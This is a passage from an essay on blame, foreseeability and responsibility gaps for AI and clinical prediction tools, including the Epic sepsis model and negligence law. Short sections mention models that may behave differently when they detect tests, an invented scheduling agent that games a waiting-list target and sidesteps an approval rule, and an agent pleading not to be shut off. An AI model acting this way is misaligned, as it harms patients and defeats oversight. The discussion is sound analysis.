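Finally, people find new uses for a model, or use it in ways its developer prefers not to consider. In *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, the legal scholar Fraser discusses "companion" chatbots, some of which encouraged users to harm themselves. Companies had made such chatbots available to children and in some cases marketed them to people with poor mental health. Users could pick deliberately cruel personalities. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people grow attached to even very crude conversational programs,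 so emotional dependency was a fairly obvious risk, even though nobody could have predicted exactly what a chatbot would write to a given teenager.

### Working out the false alarms

The hospital tool flags 80% of deteriorating patients and 10% of other patients, so a deteriorating patient is eight times as likely to set it off. A modeller can therefore calculate the odds that a warning on a given ward is right by multiplying the odds that a patient there is deteriorating by eight. In the second hospital, the odds that a patient is deteriorating are 1 to 49, which gives 8 true warnings for every 49 false ones, so about 14% of warnings are right.

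The general formula uses three quantities: *p*, the share of patients who deteriorate; *s*, the share of those patients the tool catches; and *f*, the share of the other patients it wrongly flags.

Share of warnings that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The modeller knew *s* and *f* from the company's test and could have used them to work out, in a few minutes, that about 47% of warnings would be true at a deterioration rate of 10%, 30% at 5%, 14% at 2% and 7% at 1%. The modeller could have put those four figures in the instructions without knowing which hospitals would buy the tool.

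Modellers can predict from the arithmetic that the tool will miss about four of every 20 deteriorating patients in the second hospital, but not which four. They also cannot predict from it what nurses will do when six out of seven warnings are false. Experience with other alarms suggests that nurses will start to ignore the warnings, and the trial that the hospital dropped would probably have confirmed this. In a month with 200 patients, the trial could have been expected to produce about 23 warnings, three of them true.

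So this kind of failure was foreseeable before the sale, although that particular death was not. But the calculation assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same from one hospital to another, and with real tools they often don't.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors can treat it much better if they catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

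Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, using almost 40,000 hospital stays. The model performed much worse than Epic had reported, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis later in their stay. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases.

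Much of the gap came from the choice of what to predict. Epic had identified sepsis cases partly from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it. The Michigan team used a different definition and left out scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins. But clinicians miss some cases, and a model that learns from the cases they noticed may be little help with the ones they miss. Epic's modellers could have foreseen that weakness without data from Michigan.

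*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from later outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

These results are now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it performed better than the first version at every site. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

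| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Other visits wrongly flagged | Alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The sepsis rates in the table exclude patients whom the model could not score reliably in their first hour. With those patients included, the rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%.

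The simple formula would have given the wrong answer for MetroHealth, where sepsis was less than half as common as in Michigan. If the model had wrongly flagged patients there as often as it did in Michigan, only about 6% of its alarms would have been true. The actual figure was 20%, because the rate of wrong flags was also much lower. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which was probably more common at MetroHealth. A modeller can therefore foresee that moving a model between hospitals may change its performance a great deal, but may need a local test to learn how much, or even in which direction.

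Local tests matter for the setting as well. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the model on its own patients. They acknowledge that alarms could have influenced doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders helped to define sepsis in the study, this could have made the model look more accurate than it was. They think the effect was limited, partly because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. All four sites had adjusted the model beforehand, so the results don't show how it performs without adjustment. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

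According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. In 2019 a hospital could reasonably have said that it knew of no outside evidence against the first version, but that excuse is much weaker for a hospital that has used it since 2021 without checking it locally.

### When not knowing is no excuse

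Ignorance often excuses people from blame for harm. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle is not to blame if the label looked normal, but is to blame if it was half torn off and there was time to check. Philosophers call the second case *culpable ignorance*, which is no excuse because the person should have found out the truth.

Applied to modellers, the argument is that testing is how they find things out, so a modeller who skips an obvious test answers for what it would have revealed. This is persuasive if the modeller had some reason to suspect the problem, a test or simple calculation would probably have revealed it, and the modeller could have carried it out, or asked someone else to, with reasonable effort and expense. If the test would not have revealed the problem, skipping it may have been careless, but it made no difference to the harm.

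The modeller of the hospital tool probably meets all three. Anyone who has studied medical testing knows that false alarms become a bigger problem as a condition becomes rarer, and the calculation takes minutes. The second hospital's managers are in a worse position, since they planned a trial and then cancelled it. The nurses have the best excuse. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly argues that lay users often can't realistically be expected to spot a malfunction, but that developers can foresee it once they know how such failures arise in use.

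A modeller who did not realise that a test was necessary can still be to blame for not doing it, partly because taking on a role in a trained occupation means accepting a duty to know certain things. A surgeon, for example, cannot plead ignorance of basic anatomy. This argument is weaker for a new graduate whose employer put them in charge of a medical product without training or supervision. In that case the employer is mostly to blame for the graduate's ignorance, because it knew, or could easily have discovered, what the graduate did not know.

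Blame also depends on how much the modeller knew. A modeller who worked out the 14% figure and hid it has acted much worse than one who never did the calculation. A modeller who suspects a problem and avoids checking, which lawyers call wilful blindness, falls between the two. Rane argues that the companies best able to foresee harmful behaviour currently have the least incentive to try. One likely reason is that a worrying test result leaves a record that the company knew about the danger. If blame required actual knowledge, a company could protect itself by not testing. Judging the company by what it should have known removes that advantage.

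Hindsight makes this argument easy to abuse. After a death, the warning signs look clearer than they did among hundreds of other possible problems, most of which never happened. Investigators can reduce this bias by asking which failures a competent modeller would have listed as likely before the release, and by looking at documents from that time. By this test the false alarms were foreseeable, because they could be calculated from figures available before the sale. Singh described the unreliability of billing records as well recognised, but he said so after his team had found the poor results, so that case is a little harder to judge.

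A better objection is that every test takes time and money, and a delay can hurt patients whom a good tool would have helped. A small company cannot run a trial in every hospital before making its first sale. But the table of expected warnings costs almost nothing, a one-month trial costs more, and a study of four health systems costs more still. It would be fair to blame a modeller for leaving out the table, but not for failing to run that study. If the modeller asked for a trial and a manager refused to pay, the manager is responsible for what the company then failed to learn.

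The objection that nobody imagined a particular use is sometimes decisive. If a hospital finds that the tool's scores can be used to guess which patients are likely to sue, and sells the scores to an insurer, the modeller has probably done nothing wrong. But a use may have gone unimagined only because nobody asked how the tool could be misused. A developer can look at what customers did with earlier products, invite outsiders to suggest misuses and, with a hosted model, monitor how it is used after release. Once the first reports of a misuse arrive, the developer can no longer use this objection to justify doing nothing.

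### What tests before release can miss

Testing provides less certainty than one might expect from the argument from culpable ignorance. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs in three of every 1,000 uses. A modeller who runs 1,000 independent tests still has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If a million people then use the model once a day, it will fail about 3,000 times a day. More tests would reduce the uncertainty, but only if the test cases resemble real ones.

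That condition has become harder to meet because some advanced models appear to detect tests. Some language models generate text partway through a task saying that the situation looks like a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Such remarks mean that good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for the hospital tool, which cannot distinguish a test patient from a real one. They do not prove that a model behaves worse when it does not detect a test.

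Developers also face a mathematical limit on what they can promise. They often add a *guardrail*, a program that checks a model's outputs and blocks forbidden ones. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a language model can produce any text, a perfect guardrail exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether it breaks the rule. This is easy for a list of banned phrases but impossible for a rule against programs that would ever delete a user's files, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do when it runs. Any guardrail for such a rule will let through some forbidden outputs or block some harmless ones.

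The proof does not establish how often this happens in ordinary use, and a guardrail can still be very good. Amer and colleagues also insist that the impossibility of perfection excuses nobody. They recommend that developers state what error rate they will tolerate, for what uses and against what sort of attacker. They add that software can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it watches each action of a running program and can stop it. A developer can therefore prevent programs from deleting files even without being able to predict which ones will try.

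A developer that knows its tests are weak evidence can foresee that they may have missed something, even if it can't say what. Some of its duties therefore shift to the period after release. It can release the model gradually, watch for trouble and be ready to withdraw it. Clean test results are a good excuse for a modeller who tested honestly and reported the tests' limits, but not for managers who ignored those limits.

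### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts have spent more than a century deciding how precisely a defendant must have foreseen a harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that US courts consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case:

- *Duty*: did the defendant have to take care to protect people like the claimant?
- *Breach*: did the defendant take less care than a reasonable person would have taken, given the risks they could foresee?
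- *Proximate cause*: was the injury closely enough connected to those risks for it to be fair to make the defendant pay?

To find a breach, most courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Courts are also supposed to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time.

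Proximate cause is stricter. The injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can also fail because the chain of events was too unexpected, but courts have accepted some very odd ones. In one old case, the court held that a passenger's injury was foreseeable after a collision derailed a railway engine and sent it round a circular track until it struck the passenger in a second crash.

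Duty causes the most trouble for claimants, because judges decide it and can dismiss a case before it reaches a jury. In the best-known example, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a package that turned out to contain fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted that the guard's act would hurt her. Some US states have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while others examine it there in great detail.

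Abungu focuses on *autonomous agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. In one of the article's examples, an agent that schedules operations for a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies as a result. The developer could argue that the error came from an unprecedented interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In states that look closely at the facts when deciding duty, this argument could end the case early.

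Abungu thinks a familiar kind of injury is not unforeseeable just because it happens in a new way. The article proposes that courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable to its developer when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. (*Misalignment* means that a system pursues something other than what people intended.) The developer could still argue later that it took reasonable care, or that the injury was too remote.

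This part of the argument is convincing, and it fits the rest of negligence law. If a company lets software schedule heart operations, a dangerous delay is one of the first things anyone would worry about, whatever caused it. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* takes the opposite position, arguing that AI makes errors so unusual that they leave a "foreseeability gap" in the law. It would base liability on the reason for the failure. Some of the disagreement disappears once the error is separated from the injury, because a bizarre error can still cause a foreseeable injury.

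Abungu also argues that developers choose opacity. They could use simpler models that people can understand, but prefer complex ones because these perform better, and so should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. One objection is that nearly every developer makes the same choice, but Abungu answers that courts have often found a whole industry's customs too careless.

This argument applies best where a simpler model would work, which is rarely the case for systems that hold conversations or write software. Using a simpler model also doesn't guarantee that modellers will foresee its failures. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that adds up weighted factors, yet it performed far worse in Michigan than Epic had reported. The second version, which combines many decision trees and is harder to follow, did better. In that case,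 the choice of what to predict and the lack of local tests seem to have mattered more than opacity.

Other critics object that making people pay for unforeseeable harm cannot make them more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu concedes that this has some force, but replies that the law also exists to compensate injured people, and that the prospect of paying may push developers towards safer designs generally. Those are reasonable grounds for letting a claim go ahead but poor grounds for blaming a modeller, because "misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers almost everything that could go wrong and gives little indication of what a competent person would have expected.

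Misuse and malfunction also differ from misalignment in how easy they are to foresee. According to an article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), malfunctions are straightforward because a developer should expect damage when its system breaks down, while misalignment is the difficult case. But even malfunctions can be difficult, since a developer may know that a system could break down without knowing who would get hurt.

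English law may treat developers of general-purpose models more leniently. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* introduces a legal statement published in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the developer of a narrow tool is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm under the statement, while the developer of a general model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. This makes sense if a hospital uses a general chatbot to assess emergency patients without any trials, because the hospital chose the use and could have tested it, but it makes less sense if the developer had been promoting the chatbot to hospitals.

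### Who in the supply chain could have known

Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on who is expected to foresee it. In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), Fraser and the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor ask what each participant in an AI supply chain could reasonably have foreseen. They argue that courts should examine the conditions that made harm likely instead of looking for a single wrong output with a single technical cause. These conditions include what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work.

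Engineers developed the *system safety* approach for dangerous machinery controlled by software. Its central idea, as Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, is that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls claims about a component's safety "technical artifice" if they ignore how people will use the component. That is too dismissive of component tests, since the hospital tool's error rates were necessary, though not sufficient, for predicting what would happen on the quiet wards.

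On this view, developers should also foresee how people will react to their systems. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention, but the jury still held the company partly responsible. People are known to pay less attention when a machine seems to be working well, just as nurses tune out alarms. AI Laws reports that, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a court considered whether the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI had created a foreseeable "zone of risk". That question is about the danger to users, so it does not require anyone to have predicted what the chatbot would say.

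In the invented hospital case, the modeller knew that a deteriorating patient was eight times as likely as another patient to set off the tool. The second hospital knew, or could have found in its records, that only one patient in 50 deteriorated. Neither figure is very informative alone, but anyone with both could have calculated the 14% and foreseen the failure. Each side could have obtained the missing figure by asking the other. The modeller could fairly be expected to say which figure a buyer needed, the company's sales staff to ask for it, and the hospital to check the result before relying on the tool.

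## The responsibility gap: whether harm can occur for which no one is to blame

The hospital case has plenty of people to blame. But suppose everyone had been careful and a patient had died anyway. Some philosophers think machines that learn will make such deaths much more common, and that our usual ways of assigning blame can't deal with them.

### The argument about learning machines

Matthias named the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described takes responsibility for the results. People who burn down their own house with an ordinary candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

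Learning machines don't fit this arrangement, because nobody can predict everything they will do. Matthias describes programmers losing control by degrees. The programmer of a conventional system wrote every line and can find and correct any error. The maker of a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, has no such lines to read and can only test it. Some systems also keep learning in use, by trial and error, so they make mistakes even when they are working properly. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tall building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait.

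The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. For some of the things that learning machines do, the people who make and operate them had neither the control nor the knowledge.
3. The machines themselves cannot be to blame.
4. So for some of the things that learning machines do, nobody is to blame.

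Matthias accepts that harm without blame already occurs. A technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars may be unable to stop it from falling into a hole, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such exceptions routine, but he does not think that giving up these machines is realistic.

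Step 2 is the easiest to doubt. Matthias concedes in a footnote that manufacturers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but he dismisses this because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well doesn't guarantee that any one lift will. He is right about individual lifts, but a manufacturer can also be to blame for an error rate, as in the hospital case. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. So there is a gap only where the error rate was acceptable and the manufacturer disclosed it, which covers far fewer cases than Matthias suggests.

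Matthias also discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it tells more healthy people that they have one. Matthias clears the programmer of responsibility for those false alarms, provided that people know the system's limits beforehand. He could not clear the hospital tool's modeller on the same grounds, because nobody told the second hospital how many of the tool's warnings would be false.

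### A robot war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for someone else. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

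Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they never predicted. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for blaming the commanding officer is stronger, because officers who order long-range artillery fire answer for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he was writing, but thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He thinks punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

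Sparrow finds a closer parallel to autonomous weapons in child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

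The difficulty is explaining what it means for a weapon to choose. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, it resembles artillery, and the officer is responsible for what it does. Sparrow insists that it is more than unpredictable but admits that the nature of the difference must remain "somewhat mysterious". The comparison with parents gives little reason to excuse the people who make such machines. We stop blaming parents for what their grown-up children do because the children have become responsible for themselves, and Sparrow doubts that machines ever will.

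Few people deny step 3 at present. An AI agent can generate an apology and plead not to be turned off, as an opinion article in Undark (2026) points out, but it cannot bear a sanction or repair the damage. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, holds that only something that other people's reactions can affect, mentally or physically, could be responsible, but it does not rule out that machines might one day meet this condition.

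### Four things that may be missing

Two invented cases help test the replies to this argument. The first is a **careful version of the hospital case**. The company publishes its figures, and the second hospital runs its trial and adopts the stricter setting. This setting gives far fewer false alarms but misses about six of every 20 patients who deteriorate. Nurses respond to every warning and check all other patients every four hours. A patient the tool misses dies between checks. The hospital knew this could happen, but its trial had shown that nurses ignored the warnings at the looser setting.

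In the other case, an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for. A clinic tells the agent to shorten the waiting list for scans. The agent messages patients in the middle of the night to ask whether they still want their scan, and removes the 40 who do not reply within an hour. One of them has a tumour, which goes untreated for months. The developer had tried the agent on thousands of scheduling tasks and had never seen it do anything similar.

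People who feel that something is missing after such an event may have different things in mind.

| What may be missing | The careful hospital | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Probably nobody deserves it | The clinic's manager may deserve it, for letting the agent remove patients unchecked |
| Explanation | The modeller can explain the setting, though perhaps not why the tool missed this patient | Records may show what the agent did, but not why |
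| Repair | The hospital can check patients more often | The clinic can restore the 40 patients to the list and require approval for removals |
| Payment | An insurer, the company or a public fund could pay | The same, and the clinic could also pay |

Somebody can usually supply at least part of the last three even when nobody deserves blame. The handbook chapter argues that missing blame need not be a moral tragedy. Blaming people helps to prevent further harm and shows respect for the victim, but an engineer can correct a system without anyone taking the blame, and a funeral can show respect for the dead. This argument is fairly persuasive for the careful hospital but less so for the clinic, which may not pay for the correction if nobody there has to answer for what happened. A funeral also does not establish whether anyone wronged the person who died.

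Someone can be to blame for a harm even when there is no evidence of who it was. In the chapter's example, whoever dropped the chewing gum you step in is to blame, even though you will never find them. Similarly, if the clinic had deleted its records, whoever gave the agent its permissions would be no less to blame, though the patient's family might never learn who it was. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one for difficulty in identifying who is to blame and one for misaligned control.

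### Blaming whoever switched it on

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, denies step 2 by looking for control earlier. He imagines a fully automatic car factory where a person only has to press a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots improvise a substitute and build a car that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that they are still only executing a program. Unlike a living thing, a program does not act until someone activates it, so the person who decides to start it keeps a kind of control over what follows. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon, for example, could have chosen not to and knows that such weapons may make errors.

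The handbook chapter reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting part of step 1. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew about the risk and chose to drive anyway. According to the chapter, this is enough for responsibility, though there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

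Both versions show that somebody made a free and informed choice, but not that the choice was bad. We tend to blame the driver because we imagine someone who should not have been driving. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had approved the return to driving, most of us would call the accident bad luck. The careful hospital is in much the same position, because it had good reason to think that patients would be safer when it switched on an imperfect tool.

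The argument can also lead us to blame the wrong person. Calderonio finds the "last relevant will" behind the harm in the act of pressing the button, but on a hospital ward this may be the will of a nurse who turns on a computer at the start of a shift. The modeller, who never turns it on, would escape blame however badly they had built the tool. One could extend the argument to every earlier decision to design, sell or buy the system, but it would then be the ordinary inquiry into who had been careless.

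It works better for the clinic's agent. Developers have known for years that a system may reach a numerical target by a harmful shortcut, so this kind of failure was foreseeable. The manager could have made the agent ask before removing anyone, and so is partly to blame, though more for giving it permission to act without asking than for starting it. The developer shares the blame if it encouraged customers to grant such permissions without warning them of the risk.

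Suppose instead that the clinic did require approval for removals, but the agent changed the patients' addresses, and an old program that everyone had forgotten then removed them because they appeared to live outside the clinic's area. It is much harder to say who should have expected that. Calderonio concedes that his argument may narrow the gap without entirely closing it, and this could be one of the cases it doesn't cover.

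### Blaming whoever expected to gain

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) suggests how to choose between the many people who may have contributed to the earlier decisions. Where nobody seems to be responsible, Gong would assign responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily did something that left the situation out of control and who expected to benefit personally from it. According to Gong, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. The proposal changes step 1 because it requires control only over whether the situation would become uncontrolled, not over the harm itself.

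This proposal fits the case of the clinic's agent well. The developer makes money by selling software that works unsupervised, and the clinic's managers hoped to save on staff. The nurse who turned on the hospital computer would not be held responsible, having expected no gain from it. The proposal also directs attention to companies, as Matthias now wants. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

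But expecting to gain from a risk is a better reason to make someone pay for harm than to blame them. Surgeons earn money from operations they know to be risky, and we do not blame a careful surgeon when a patient dies of a known complication. Similarly, it may be fair to make the company in the careful hospital case pay out of its profits, but it has still done nothing wrong.

Modellers are an awkward case for Gong because they earn salaries. If a salary counts as a personal benefit, the test hardly distinguishes a junior employee from the company's owners. If it does not, there may be nobody in some gaps who meets the test. For example, a volunteer might build the hospital tool for free, and a public hospital might install it only to help its patients. If gaining experience or a good reputation were treated as a benefit, almost everyone would count as expecting to benefit from almost everything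 they do.

### An old puzzle in new machines

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the responsibility gap to how we think about responsibility, so it may have little to do with machines. They connect it to an old dispute about *reactive attitudes*, the feelings such as resentment and gratitude that we have towards people because of how they treat us or others. Some philosophers think that facts about a person's control and knowledge come first and determine whether we are right to resent them. Others think that our practice of holding each other responsible comes first, and that being responsible just means being someone it is appropriate to treat in this way.

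Someone who starts from the facts may find that nobody met the conditions for blame, however angry the victims are. Those who start from the practice of blaming will ask whether it makes sense to resent the developer, and may add that practices can change. The disagreement is therefore about step 1, and no discovery about neural networks would settle it.

The careful hospital case supports this view. If we replace the tool with a blood test from the 1970s that also missed 30% of cases, the death and the question about blame stay the same. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) likewise argues that the gap reduces to older problems about harm that many people contribute to and about whether a group itself can be responsible.

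If a clerk removed 40 patients from the waiting list for failing to answer a message in the middle of the night, the clerk would be to blame, because any adult would know better. When the clinic gives the clerk's job to an agent, the same thing can happen without anyone having decided to do it. Technology affects how often we have to face such cases, which worried Matthias, though Oimann and Tollon may well be right that the philosophical question is old.

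### Volunteering to answer

None of these replies shows that someone deserves blame in every case. We could also accept this and give the victims something else. People can create duties for themselves by making promises. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener returns to an earlier proposal that people can take responsibility for AI's harms in a similar way, by declaring that they do.

This does not deny any of the four steps. A person takes on answerability rather than blame, because blame requires a fault and nobody can acquire a fault by declaring one. A declaration made before or after the harm would give the victims a right to an explanation, and perhaps an apology, that they would otherwise lack. The declaration has to come from someone involved in making or using the system. If a stranger offered to answer for the patient's death, the family would probably be baffled or insulted.

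In the careful hospital case, the hospital's chief executive could tell the family, "I answer for our decision to use this tool," then explain why the hospital accepted a tool that misses some patients and report back on any changes. The developer of the clinic's agent could make a similar commitment to patients before selling the agent.

An obvious weakness is that people may not volunteer. A company that fears a lawsuit will probably keep quiet, and the least scrupulous companies are the least likely to come forward. A company might also press a junior modeller to volunteer in order to shield its managers. Employers could make answerability a condition of certain senior jobs. More people would then answer for harm, but the choice would no longer be entirely theirs. Kiener also takes seriously the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it.

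### Answering without fault

Kiener replies to that complaint by arguing that the responsibility was there all along. On this account, a person is *strictly answerable* for harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. They need not have done anything wrong. In Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but would be callous to dismiss it as bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if there is little to say beyond "I did my best, but I failed".

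The argument for this draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and you can't, you have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver had a duty to avoid hitting people and, having hit someone, has a duty to do the next best thing. Kiener argues that this includes answering to the parents. Kiener calls this the best explanation of our reactions to such cases but does not claim that the argument is conclusive.

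If Kiener is right, step 1 may be true of blame but is false of answerability, and far more people are answerable than we might expect. In one example, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief clearing for a safe road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. So are any testers, designers and executives who contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes. Kiener concludes that AI gives us too much responsibility rather than too little. Victims can't realistically question everyone, and it would be unfair to pick out a few people arbitrarily. It helps if some people volunteer to answer, because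 accepting their offer isn't unfair to them.

Whether this is fair to the modeller depends on what answering involves. In the careful hospital case, the modeller contributed to the death and had a duty to guard against missed patients, so Kiener's conditions apply. It seems reasonable to expect the modeller to explain the tool's weaknesses to an inquiry. Letting every family demand a personal explanation would be much harsher, because the modeller's work affects far more people than a lorry driver's. If 200 hospitals like this one each treat 10,000 patients a year, the tool will miss about 12,000 deteriorating patients a year while working as intended. If just one in 100 of those patients dies as a result, 120 families a year could demand answers from the same blameless employee. The company can pay people to meet those families, so it should answer to them, using an honest account from the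 modeller.

For the families, a duty to answer may be too light a burden on the company, which could send 120 sympathetic letters and go on selling the tool unchanged. Kiener argues that once people have a fair way of demanding answers, it is unclear why they would also need blame, unless the answers reveal a fault. But a family that has lost its main income needs money as well as an explanation, whether or not anyone was at fault. Kiener distinguishes strict answerability from strict liability, the legal rule that can make people pay without fault, so the two could operate together.

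Kiener's conditions also make answerability depend on luck. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up and crash, but Carol's backup system has a fault that would have caused the same crash if the settings had not. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did not cause the crash. The family might reasonably want to hear from Carol too, especially if the same backup system is in thousands of other cars.

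Strict answerability is most useful in the case of the clinic's agent. If people owed answers only when they were at fault, the patient with the tumour would have to prove carelessness before anyone had to explain anything, and might never find that proof without an explanation. Under Kiener's account, the patient can question the clinic and the developer straight away. The clinic and developer may not be able to say why the agent removed 40 people from the list, but Kiener doesn't require an answer to be a detailed technical report. However, a developer that cannot find the cause can't honestly promise that the agent will never do such a thing again, so it should take away the agent's power to remove anyone.

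## Many hands: how responsibility is shared in teams and supply chains

Cases where nobody did anything wrong are probably less common than cases where many people contributed and it is unclear what each should answer for. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of *many hands* in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

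"Even in principle" makes this a strong claim. An inquiry into the hospital death might fail because nobody kept minutes, and better records would fix that. Thompson thought an inquiry with good records could still struggle to say who was responsible. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) replies that such conclusions are too quick and result mainly from the method used to reach them. Finding out who did what is also difficult in practice, and computers have made it harder.

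### Four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems, including many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies all four to machine learning.

Nissenbaum found **many hands** at several levels. No single person in a company makes every decision about a program, and different groups write different parts of it. The program also depends on other programs and on hardware that can fail. Machine learning adds more levels. The makers of a hospital tool might start from a model that another company trained on data gathered by a university. That model also had many makers, so the same problem arises with it. If those makers never specified what the model was suitable for, they may share the blame for a bad use. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful than Thompson because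 they regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet.

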